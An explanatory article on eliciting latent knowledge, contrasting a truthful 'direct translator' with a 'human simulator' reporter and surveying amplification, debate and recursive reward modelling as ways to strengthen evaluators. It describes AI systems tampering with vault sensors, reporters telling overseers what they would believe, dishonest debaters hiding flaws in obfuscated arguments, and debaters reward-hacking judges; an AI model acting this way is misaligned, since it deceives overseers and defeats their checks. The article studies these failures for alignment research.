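# The human simulator problem and the divide between strengthening evaluators and eliciting latent knowledge

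## A toy case of an AI that guards a diamond and answers questions about it

The human simulator problem is a difficulty in training AI systems to answer questions truthfully. Developers often train such systems on human judgements, where people mark answers as right or wrong and training favours whatever earns good marks. If the people judge correctly, a system can earn equally good marks by reporting the truth or by predicting what the people will believe. The two policies give different answers only where the people would be wrong, which is also where a truthful answer is most useful. The problem is how to get a model trained on human judgements to report the truth in those cases.

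Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined this question in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is ARC's term for the problem of training a model to report information that it uses in its task but may not state when asked. One response is to use methods such as amplification and debate to strengthen the evaluator, the person (with or without AI assistance) whose judgements supply the training signal. ARC argued that the problem would remain even if those methods worked, and that a solution would probably have to use information from inside the model. The argument starts from an invented case about a diamond in a vault.

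### Training on human labels

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. To train one on human labels, developers collect questions, have people supply or grade the answers, and compute a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the ones people approved, whether or not those are true. An algorithm called gradient descent then changes the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The labels constrain the network's answers to the training questions, but its answers to all other questions depend on which rule it happened to learn.

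Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post for general readers, illustrates the point with superstitions. Suppose trainers ask what happens when someone breaks a mirror. They mark "seven years of bad luck" as wrong and accept the reply that nothing happens and only the superstitious think otherwise. A network could fit these labels by giving the accepted reply to every question, even one about sticking a fork in an electrical socket. Adding the fork question to the training set rules out that strategy but leaves others, such as giving whatever answer would win the most votes on a question-and-answer website. And if the trainers ever mark a false answer as right, "say what the trainer thinks is true" still fits all the labels, but "tell the truth" does not.

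### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

ARC's imaginary building, the SmartVault, protects a diamond from thieves. It has many sensors and actuators, and the owner does not know how to work them all, so an AI operates them. The core of this AI is a predictor that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next if the vault carries out those actions. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the outcome looks good. Developers train another model to predict these judgements, and the AI searches over many action sequences for one whose predicted video scores well.

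Some of these sequences are too complicated for any person to follow, so people can judge them only by their results. A plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal scores well, but so does one that ends with a convincing fake on the pedestal or, in Astral Codex Ten's version, a photograph of the diamond taped over the lens. If the predicted videos look the same, the search has no basis for favoring the plan that keeps the diamond safe. Astral Codex Ten stresses that even an AI that could easily stop the thief might earn more reward by helping him.

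Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install more cameras and other independent sensors, but they decline to rely on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all. An owner who must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself is also in a dangerous position.

Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond. To do this, the predictor must somehow represent the screen. Christiano gave a simpler example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a talk with the same title as the report. A model that forecasts the next frame of a video may infer the positions and velocities of the objects in it, because these help with the forecast. ARC calls such information latent knowledge. ARC has no formal definition of "knowledge" and relies on informal signs. One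 important sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks a fact and improves the model's predictions by doing so.

To get at this information, developers add a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is a second output component, or "head", that uses the predictor's computation about what is going on to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still there?" With an honest reporter, the owner could reject a plan because the answer was "no", without understanding how the plan interferes with the camera. ARC deliberately asks only about concrete facts that a person can easily understand, and sets aside borderline cases, such as a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years.

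### Two reporters that share a predictor

A Bayes net is a diagram of a probability model. Each node stands for a variable, such as the voltage on a wire or the location of a diamond, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Once the values of some nodes are known, a calculation called inference gives the probabilities of the rest.

ARC supposes that the predictor and the evaluator each reason with their own Bayes net. The predictor fixes the nodes for the earlier video and the actions, infers the others, and reads off the later video. The evaluator sees the actions and the whole video, infers the remaining nodes in her net, and answers from the nodes relevant to the question. The two nets may represent the world quite differently. For example, the predictor might have a node for what is at each point in space, while the evaluator might have a single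 node for the diamond, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

The direct translator computes the evaluator's nodes from the predictor's nodes. In this example, it searches the points in space for the one containing the diamond and sets the evaluator's location node to the value that covers that point. The human simulator takes only the earlier video, the actions and the predicted later video from the predictor. It then does inference in the evaluator's net, as she would if she saw that evidence.

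The contrast fits in two short formulas. Let z be the state of the predictor's net after inference, a the actions, and v(z) the video, both the part already seen and the part predicted. Let T be the translation from the predictor's nodes to the evaluator's, H the evaluator's inference from video and actions, and q the step from her nodes to an answer. Then:

- Direct translator: answer = q(T(z))
- Human simulator: answer = q(H(v(z), a))

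Both reporters finish with the same step, q, and differ only in how they fill in the evaluator's nodes. A fact recorded in z affects the human simulator's answer only if it leaves a sign she could recognise in the video or the actions.

Christiano and colleagues also wrote both reporters as code for a much simpler world, the Game of Life. This is a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor holds a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. The evaluators see only counts of live cells in large blocks, and they think in terms of objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. Suppose someone asks how likely such an object is to be at a given place and time. The direct translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up the object and adds the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern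 appears there and then. The human simulator turns each history into block counts, works out what an evaluator would infer from them, and averages the resulting beliefs, weighted by each history's probability.

The code shows that the two reporters are well-defined, different programs that run on the same input, but it does not show that a translation exists for every predictor. The right translation is clear in the Game of Life because ARC designed both views of the world. ARC admits that, in general, it cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why anyone should expect them to exist.

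### An easy case and an undetectable theft

In the first scenario, a weak AI runs the vault. A thief takes the diamond and leaves, and the camera shows an empty pedestal. The predictor's nodes represent the diamond as being in the thief's pack. The direct translator converts this into the evaluator's terms and answers that the diamond is gone. The human simulator works out what an evaluator would conclude from the video of the empty pedestal and gives the same answer. The two would also agree if the weak AI tampered with the camera so clumsily that anyone watching would notice.

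In the next case, a much stronger AI chooses the plan. The thief puts a flawless picture of the room in front of the camera and then removes the diamond. The video shows the diamond on its pedestal throughout, and no person can work out from the action sequence what happened. The predictor forecasts this video correctly because its nodes register both the picture and the theft. The direct translator reads the diamond's position from those nodes and answers "no". The human simulator answers "yes" because that is what an evaluator would conclude from the video.

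The owner rejects the plan if the reporter is a direct translator but approves it if the reporter is a human simulator. The human simulator only gives the answer she would have given herself after watching the video, so the search can choose tampering as easily as it could without a reporter. She also can't count on discovering the theft later. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked entrants to allow for tampering that no further action would reveal, because the camera and actuators might by then be connected to a convincing simulation instead of the room.

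### Why equal loss leaves the outcome undecided

Most developers would first try what ARC calls the baseline strategy. They would train the reporter only on questions that people can answer with great confidence, using scenarios in which a weak AI runs the vault, and hope that it also answers honestly in scenarios that people cannot judge. ARC finds this hope initially plausible because the predictor already has an understanding of the situation, and the reporter may most naturally answer questions by translating that understanding into human language.

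However, the evaluators are right about every scenario in this training set. The direct translator and the human simulator therefore give the same answers and have the same loss, so the labels cannot determine which one gradient descent produces. That depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training procedure to arrive at some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well. ARC claims only that nobody has given a good argument that this bias favours the direct translator, not that the bias favours the human simulator.

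The human simulator is harder to dismiss than the countless absurd functions that fit any finite set of data. Christiano and colleagues ignore, for example, a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it answers "banana". They expect a realistic regulariser, a term in the training loss that favours some models over others with equally good answers, to rule it out. But people produced the labels by watching videos and drawing conclusions, and the human simulator reproduces that process. It even has an advantage if the evaluators make errors, because it copies their mistakes while the direct translator is penalised for answering correctly. ARC mostly assumes error-free labels, which strengthens its case because careless labelling then cannot explain the difficulty.

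### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC describes its method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a test case, which is a way the predictor and the evaluators might work that could make the strategy fail. The builder then says which reporter the strategy should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter it might produce instead. The builder can reply that the test case is inconsistent or that training would produce the good reporter. If the reply fails, the builder needs a new strategy. The SmartVault argument is one round of this game. The baseline is the proposal, a pair of mismatched Bayes nets is the test case, and the human simulator is the bad reporter.

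To win, the breaker needs a case where the model understands the question and knows the right answer, but gives one that is unambiguously wrong, not just doubtful. The undetectable theft is such a case, because the predictor can get the video right only by taking into account that the diamond was removed.

A strategy succeeds in the worst case, in ARC's sense, if it gets the model to report what it knows no matter how training has shaped the model internally. One coherent counterexample, even an improbable one, is enough to defeat it. ARC is therefore not troubled that the Bayes nets are unrealistic. It accepts that real networks reason in messier ways, with many shortcuts and heuristics. But a predictor could reason at least partly like a Bayes net, so a worst-case strategy has to handle that case, and ARC doubts that messiness would make honesty any easier to train. In *My research methodology*,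 Christiano had already aimed to find methods that work however the empirical facts about neural networks turn out. He and his co-authors worry that a method suited to human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to replace it.

The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that under this standard it may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models, but says the standard lets researchers consider many ideas quickly. A counterexample shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work. How often the strategy would fail on the models developers actually train is an empirical question, and the center told entrants that situations like its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice".

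ARC also requires a solution to be competitive, meaning it uses only a little more computation than the unsafe training method it replaces. The finished model should run about as fast as the original and do its main task about as well. One reason is that if safe training cost far more, some developers would have a strong incentive to skip it. The requirement also rules out relying on unlimited time and assistance, which might eventually let people learn everything the predictor has learned and check its answers themselves.

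### A false answer without a motive to deceive

The human simulator differs from a scheming model, which has aims of its own, behaves well in training because this serves those aims, and behaves differently once it is in use. Christiano's *My research methodology* calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists correction. The human simulator need not do either. It applies the same procedure to every input, during training and afterwards, and that procedure gives a false answer whenever the evidence would mislead an evaluator. Similarly, a person whose job was to forecast jury verdicts could do it perfectly while innocent people went to prison, without wishing them any harm.

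Such a reporter is dangerous in the vault because the search over plans selects whatever leads to a good-looking video and a reassuring answer. Like the reporter, the search can mislead without intending to.

ARC treats models that carry out their own internal optimisation, including schemers, as a further difficulty for ELK. It was unsure how much of ELK's remaining difficulty comes from matching the predictor's model of the world to the evaluator's, and estimated the share at anywhere from 5% to 50%. ARC sees the two problems as connected because both require a way to favour an honest model over another with the same training loss. But a developer who established that a model had no hidden aims would still not know which of the two reporters she had trained.

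## Strengthening the evaluator with amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling

The owner of the vault approves a bad plan because she does not understand it. One remedy is to give her AI assistants that help her understand, which improves her judgements and any model trained on them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, name amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate as methods of this kind. All three rely on the idea that people can use increasingly capable AI systems to judge increasingly difficult work.

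Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate debate with a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a program that someone reviews before the program's owners accept it. The example also works for amplification and recursive reward modelling. Suppose a model has written a very long pull request and a software engineer must decide whether the code is correct. She doesn't have time to read all of it, and she might miss a fault even if she read every line.

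### Three ways to review a long pull request

Amplification breaks the engineer's question into smaller ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the basic step, written Amp(M), as a person answering a question with access to a model M. At first M is weak, so the engineer asks it things it can already answer, such as what a certain function returns for an empty list, and works out from the replies whether the pull request is correct. Developers then train M to copy her final answer without going through the intermediate questions. This version, called imitative amplification, doesn't require her to grade anything.

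The improved M can answer questions about whole files, so in the next round the engineer can handle a larger pull request. After many rounds, M should answer roughly as a huge organisation of engineers would if each handled one small question and passed the result up. M can also save the engineer time by answering some questions in her place, such as those where it is confident.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue in front of a judge. One writes the code and the other reviews it. The reviewer might claim that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then attacks one step, a call to a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. The engineer can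 then decide who is right by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the pull request. Her verdict sets both debaters' rewards, and whatever one gains the other loses. If the reviewer can expose any fault, the coder does best by writing code without faults.

Irving and colleagues also proved that a judge with little computing power can settle problems far too hard for her to solve alone by watching a suitably structured debate. The debaters keep splitting a claim into simpler claims, and the judge checks only the last one. If every claim has ten parts and the splitting goes ten levels deep, there are ten billion claims at the bottom, but a single debate passes through only ten levels. Their proof relies on the debaters having unlimited computing power.

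Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, extends a common training method in which people score a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the scores, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted scores. The recursive version uses models trained this way on easy tasks to help people score harder ones. The engineer might begin by scoring short tests and summaries of single functions, which she can check herself. Models trained on those scores then write tests and summaries that help her score whole pull requests. Developers use her pull request scores to train a new reward model, which they use to train the model that writes the code.

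This only works if the helpers simplify scoring faster than the work becomes harder to score. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews mixed evidence from earlier studies. Model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the models sometimes reported flaws that did not exist. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own outputs were also harder to criticise.

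### An evaluator who knows the model's reasons

Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), calls methods like these "amplified oversight". The goal is a training signal as good as a person could give if they "understood all of the reasons that the AI system produced the output" and could reflect on their decision without limit. The plan's example is a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. One possible method it suggests is to train two copies of a model to point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge.

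Meeting this goal takes more than correct verdicts. An engineer who rejects a pull request because a test failed has judged correctly, but she may not know why the model wrote the faulty line or what other effects it predicted the line would have. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about research on debate, sets a similar standard, under which the process behind any answer people rely on should lead back to a situation in which a person fully understood why the answer was correct.

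People can sometimes judge an AI's choice well without understanding it, by waiting to see what happens. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano gave the example of an AI that has sent a hundred billion emails and may know much better than its user which wording a friend will like. The user can wait and judge the friend's reply, or look back three years later and judge the friendship. Waiting longer makes the judgement easier, but also gives the AI more room to manipulate what the user looks at. Assisted evaluation is meant to let people judge well beforehand. Christiano described it as a gradual, inductive process in which each generation of AI helps people answer harder questions, and their answers train the next generation.

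Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of this programme, doubted that dividing up the work preserves understanding. He imagined a chain of people who each work for one day, long enough to learn algebra but no more. He asked how they could invent an optimisation method that depends on calculus without blindly carrying out steps that none of them understood. If nobody in the chain understood the method, they couldn't tell whether it was being put to good use. Christiano replied that they disagreed about how far mental work can be broken into parts, and that he hoped to settle this with experiments on simple tasks.

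### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported tests of debate in which people played every role and the debaters argued over physics problems too hard for the judges. Dishonest debaters at first exploited vague or ambiguous language, so the researchers changed the rules. For example, they let a debater ask an opponent's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, what a statement meant. None of the changes stopped a dishonest debater from constructing a long argument for a false answer in which some step was wrong but neither side could tell which.

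Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this obfuscated arguments problem with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims of each one that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't say which because he can't find a factor.

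Barnes and Christiano also describe a trick from logic that works for almost any subject. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false. She then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She can split each of them again in the same way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 statements, only one of which is false. A judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find it true.

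The coder in the pull request could likewise divide "this code is correct" into a thousand claims about individual functions, 999 of them true. An experienced reviewer might be sure the design can't work but be unable to say where it fails. The judge can't take the reviewer's word for it, because a dishonest reviewer could raise the same objection to good code. Amplification has the same weakness, since the engineer may split her question into smaller ones that M cannot answer. She can't always tell such a split from a good one without working through the whole tree of questions.

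Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was short enough for a debater to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. They believed many important decisions had no such argument to support them.

One response, from earlier work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is to make the debater write out the entire argument in a form people can judge. The coder would have to explain every piece of the program in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a short computation for an AI may correspond to an argument too long for the AI to feasibly write out.

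Brown-Cohen and colleagues' newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, keeps the splitting but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. It has two players, a prover called Alice and an estimator called Bob:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob states how probable he thinks it is.
2. Alice divides the claim into smaller claims, and Bob assigns probabilities to them.
3. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
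4. They divide that claim in turn, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

Alice earns points when she correctly says whether Bob's probability for a claim is too high or too low, and Bob loses the same number. Until the last round, Bob's error is how far his probability for a claim is from what his probabilities for its parts imply. In the last round, it is how far his probability is from the human judgement.

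Suppose Alice has hidden one false claim among q claims, and neither player can locate it. Bob gives each claim a probability of 1/q of being false. Alice will therefore probably choose a true claim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 1/q. If she hides a false claim the same way at the next level, his error falls to 1/q² or less, so obfuscation gains her almost nothing.

Bob could also use low probabilities to defeat a sound argument, so the theorem requires a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, errors must reverse a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ = 4 regardless of the number of studies. But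 a conclusion that needs all q of its parts to be true has ρ = q, so long chains of reasoning are fragile.

The theorem has two halves. Let d be the number of levels of splitting. The first half assumes that Alice can correctly answer every smaller claim that comes up and that her way of dividing the problem is ρ-stable, apart from a small fraction of questions. If she is honest, her expected score on nearly all questions is then at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. The second half makes neither assumption. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can hold her average score to at most

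P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. His computation also grows exponentially with the number of parts at each level, so Alice can divide a claim into only a few parts at a time.

False arguments therefore lose on average even when they are obfuscated, but true arguments are guaranteed to win only if they are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol will reject some correct answers, because it cannot distinguish a true argument from a false one when both depend on delicate splits. This limit could matter for software, where a single wrong character can break a program. In their version of the code review, Alice supplies many overlapping tests so that her case does not depend on any one of them.

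The guarantee also depends on people judging the final small claims correctly and on training finding the best strategies. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition.

### How much assistance improves judges in experiments

In early experiments, debate often helped the judge when the debaters could read a text that she could not see, probably in part because they quoted the relevant passages to her. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped less or not at all. The code review is closer to this second situation, because the engineer can see the whole program.

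Elasky and colleagues studied that situation with AI judges, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic, another copy of the strong model, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, they also ran a "consultancy", in which the proposer argued without a critic. They measured performance with macro-F1, a score that counts correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge gains little by approving everything.

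The critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no detectable difference for the other two. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking after the critic's input. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

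Elasky and colleagues found that removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, although in theory debate works through repeated rounds that lead the judge to one small claim. They did not train the debaters, so further rounds might still be useful in training.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people as judges on questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements over three turns each. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

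Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser arguing for one answer, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, which could easily be chance. When groups of judges cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are real improvements, but guessing between the two statements would have given about 50%, and the debate group began below that level, so it had more room to improve. Judges who read a debate on one question and then answered a related one went from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as transfer, but the difference was not statistically significant.

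AI judges benefited less consistently from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall was not quite statistically significant. In panels of similar judges that discussed the question, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. In more varied panels, they corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

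Debate depends on truth having some advantage over falsehood, and there is some evidence that it does. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models were most persuasive when they defended positions they held. But arguing against those positions could lead them to produce more elaborate, higher-quality arguments, which is a problem for a judge who decides by the quality of the arguments.

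Training debaters on a judge's verdicts is a harder test than using debate to assist the judge, because the debaters can learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting faults in the judge's scoring. Carro and colleagues call this line of work the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. They also cite another 2026 experiment in which debate training improved answers to mathematics problems, but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

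Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best at a given gap in skill between evaluator and model. But in all four games, oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Knowledge that assistance may never produce

Obfuscated arguments and careless judges both lead the evaluator to judge badly, and a better protocol or a better critic could fix either problem. In 2020, Christiano raised a different worry, that a model might know things that no amount of assistance to the evaluator would reveal.

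He called information accessible if people can obtain it in one of two ways. They can check it directly, perhaps with the help of other accessible information, or a model trained to report something checkable can also report it correctly without further training. For example, a model trained to predict the next day might also predict the next month. Information is inaccessible if people can't reach it by any combination of these two routes.

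His main example is a model that predicts what a person called Alice will say. Developers can check its predictions against her actual words. To predict well, the model may build a detailed picture of what she is thinking, but nobody can check a description of her thoughts in the same way. The model is also unlikely to describe her thoughts unprompted, since that would take extra machinery to turn its internal picture into words. If developers reward it for plausible descriptions, they may get a human simulator instead.

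One reader objected to the second route because, on matters nobody can check, people can't distinguish a model whose reports are correct from one whose reports are wrong. The reader concluded that the information is hardly accessible in any useful sense. Christiano's definition requires only that the reports be correct. It specifies what the evaluator could learn but gives her no way to test whether she has learned it.

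The worry is that amplification and debate will miss knowledge that comes from experience. A programmer may sense that some code will be hard to maintain but be unable to give any reason except that such hunches have usually been right. A model could have many intuitions like this from its training data. Debate works best on knowledge that can be laid out as a series of steps, which may not be possible for these intuitions. Christiano thought it implausible that amplification or debate could be a complete solution by itself, because both would eventually fail to bring out some of what a model knows. He expected this to become dangerous if some AI systems could use such knowledge for their own goals while people could not use it for theirs.

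Christiano told a reader who asked that he had not become more pessimistic about amplification. He was trying to identify its hardest cases, which he suspected would be hard for other approaches too. He still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy to start scaling up, but thought there was a significant chance that the eventual solution would look completely different.

In 2021 Christiano turned to the human simulator. Besides copying evaluators' mistakes, it has an advantage noted in the discussion of *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. A true answer can be worded in many ways, and training favours the wording a person would have chosen. Christiano suggested penalising a model only when its answer was unambiguously worse than another. The comparisons must be this clear-cut, according to the discussion of *A problem and three ideas*, because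 the honest model loses unless it does exactly as well as the model that predicts people. He also proposed changes to the learning process, but *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up to work with him, reports numerous problems with them and patches for only some.

Better judgements can at most bring the two models to the same level, and the undetectable theft example starts from that point. In *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano describes an idealised person who makes no reasoning errors but would still be wrong about the diamond, because she answers only from what she observes. Her assistants can correct her only by showing her more evidence that reveals the theft.

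## Why better labels do not select the honest reporter

AI assistants can correct many of an evaluator's mistakes. Whether this makes training favour the direct translator depends on how often each reporter disagrees with her labels. Suppose that every question has a yes-or-no answer and that the model knows the right one. Write x for a scenario and a question about it, T(x) for the answer the model knows, and H_k(x) for the verdict of an evaluator of strength k, where a larger k means more skill, time or assistance. Take a reporter's loss to be the share of training cases in which its answer differs from her label. Then:

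- Direct translator: loss = P(H_k(x) ≠ T(x))
- Simulator of this evaluator: loss = P(H_k(x) ≠ H_k(x)) = 0

The translator's loss is the evaluator's error rate. Better assistance lowers it, perhaps to zero, but the simulator's loss is zero from the start and stays there as the evaluator improves, because each evaluator has a simulator that matches her answers. Christiano and colleagues use the term "human simulator" even for a reporter that reasons with the best picture of the world people could reach with AI help. Such a reporter might draw on far more knowledge than any living person has, but it would still answer with what the evidence would lead people to believe.

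### A thousand labelled scenarios

Suppose developers collect 1,000 scenarios. Without help, the evaluator gets 100 of them wrong. With AI assistants she corrects 80 of those mistakes, still errs on the other 20, and makes no new ones. The losses are then:

| Labels used in training | Direct translator | Simulator of the unaided evaluator | Simulator of the aided evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided evaluator, 1,000 labels | 10% | 0% | 8% |
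| Aided evaluator, 1,000 labels | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| Aided evaluator without her 20 wrong labels | 0% | 8.2% | 0% |

On the unaided evaluator's labels, the translator does worse than the reporter that copies her, because the translator is right in 100 cases where she is wrong. On the aided evaluator's labels, the translator does better than that reporter, by 2% to 8%, but still worse than a simulator of the aided evaluator.

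If the developers drop the 20 wrong labels, the translator and this simulator both agree with all 980 that remain, but they still give opposite answers in the 20 removed scenarios. Dropping the wrong labels removes the translator's penalty without adding one for the simulator.

Correcting the 20 labels would penalise the simulator of the aided evaluator. But whoever corrects them must know the right answers, so she is a stronger evaluator, and a simulator of her would also get those 20 right. The same problem recurs with each stronger evaluator until one knows everything the model knows about the questions that matter. Her simulator and the translator would then agree everywhere, and it would not matter which one the developers had trained. ARC's argument therefore applies only if the model knows something relevant that the best available evaluator does not.

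Better reasoning alone cannot always close that gap. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers two worlds that produce identical observations. The translator tells them apart, while the human simulator gives the same answer for both. If the diamond is safe in one world and gone in the other, an evaluator who judges by the observations must give both the same label, so one label is wrong. If the first world makes up 3% of the training cases and the second 1%, her error rate is at least 1% unless she leaves some cases unlabeled.

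The same limit applies to the idealised evaluator in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, whose answers follow a formula:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is the question, ω is what she observes, s is a possible history of the world as she understands it, and O(s) is what she would observe in that history. The formula depends on the real world only through ω.

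Developers might also use the 80 corrected cases as a test instead of as training data. A commenter in the discussion of *a problem and three ideas* summarises a similar scheme, in which developers train a model on confident answers from a simple labelling process, then test it on harder questions where a more complex process gives a different answer. If the model fails, they start again. In the example, they would train on the 900 scenarios that both evaluators get right and test on the 80 that only the aided evaluator gets right.

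A simulator of the unaided evaluator would fail all 80. The commenter thought that a model which passed had probably learned to answer honestly, but a simulator of the aided evaluator would also pass. To rule out that simulator, developers would need a reason to think that training on the simpler labels rarely produces it. Christiano hoped that amplification might provide one by making the complex process hard to simulate. A model cannot predict itself very well, so simulating an evaluator who works with copies of the model might be harder than answering honestly. Assistance would then have a benefit beyond better labels, but only if the training procedure favours the easier computation.

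### How a search finds the remaining errors

The error rate of twenty wrong answers in a thousand applies to scenarios like those in the training set. The vault's AI searches for the plans that look best instead of choosing at random, so errors that are rare in those scenarios can be common among the plans it chooses.

Christiano and colleagues give an example about checking a reporter's answers for consistency, and its figures also illustrate this effect. A robber intends to steal the diamond. With ordinary plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time, and in about half of those cases it is gone.

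Some plans also repeatedly read one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby memory as a first step towards corrupting the camera. With these plans, the chance of tampering is 49%, while the chance of stopping the robber is still 1%. The diamond looks safe about half the time, but in about 98% of those cases it is gone.

The evaluator can see the repeated reads but doesn't know what they do, and still puts the chance of tampering at 1%. So when the diamond looks safe, she thinks a successful defence and tampering are equally likely. A human simulator reports her view. Its answers, averaged over all outcomes, put the diamond's chance of being safe at about 25% under the memory-reading plans and about 1% under the ordinary ones, so a search that relies on those answers will choose the memory-reading plans. The direct translator reports about 1% for both, so tampering gives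 a plan no advantage in the search.

This can happen even if the evaluator is careful. She only has to misjudge some plans that the search can reach, and a more powerful search can reach more of the plans she misjudges.

### How clean the labels would have to be

A wrong label favours the simulator only if the simulator can predict it, as it could if the evaluator reliably believed a convincing fake. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* therefore focuses on predictable errors. If 5 of the aided evaluator's 20 mistakes were random slips, a simulator of her usual judgement would get those 5 labels wrong too. Its loss would be 0.5%, compared with 2% for the translator.

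If training favoured the translator for some reason besides the labels, it could select the translator despite a few predictable labelling errors. Suppose this advantage can offset a 0.5% difference in loss, and all 20 wrong labels among the 1,000 are predictable. The translator's loss is then 2%, so training still selects the simulator. If the developers find and remove 16 of the wrong labels, the translator's loss falls to 4 in 984, or about 0.4%, and training selects the translator.

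This is one reason Christiano and colleagues put label errors second. They expect any method that favours the translator on perfect labels to have some margin of this kind. By their account, Yudkowsky gives errors more weight because he expects the best predictor of a person's labels to include a model of that person, which would be a problem with a sufficiently powerful AI. Christiano and colleagues see this as a disagreement about which part of the problem to work on first.

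They suggest several ways to reduce errors. One is an AI critic that could point out how the evaluator might be wrong, so that she withholds judgement when in doubt. They expect this to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what she will believe. She can withhold judgement often, as long as she stays confident about enough cases. How confident she needs to be depends on how many labels training requires. With a billion labels, an error rate of one in a billion still means one wrong label on average. If 10,000 labels were enough, an error rate of one in 100,000 would leave about a 90% chance of having no errors.

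Training with fewer labels could still produce a human simulator, because a reporter might learn to simulate people quickly by reusing the predictor's existing model of how they think. The hardest cases may also need many labels, because the honest reporter is complicated there.

Developers could also look for the wrong labels that determine which reporter training selects. If there are only a few, each should have an unusually large effect on answers to questions where the two reporters disagree. Developers could estimate these effects mathematically, then discard the suspicious labels or check them more carefully.

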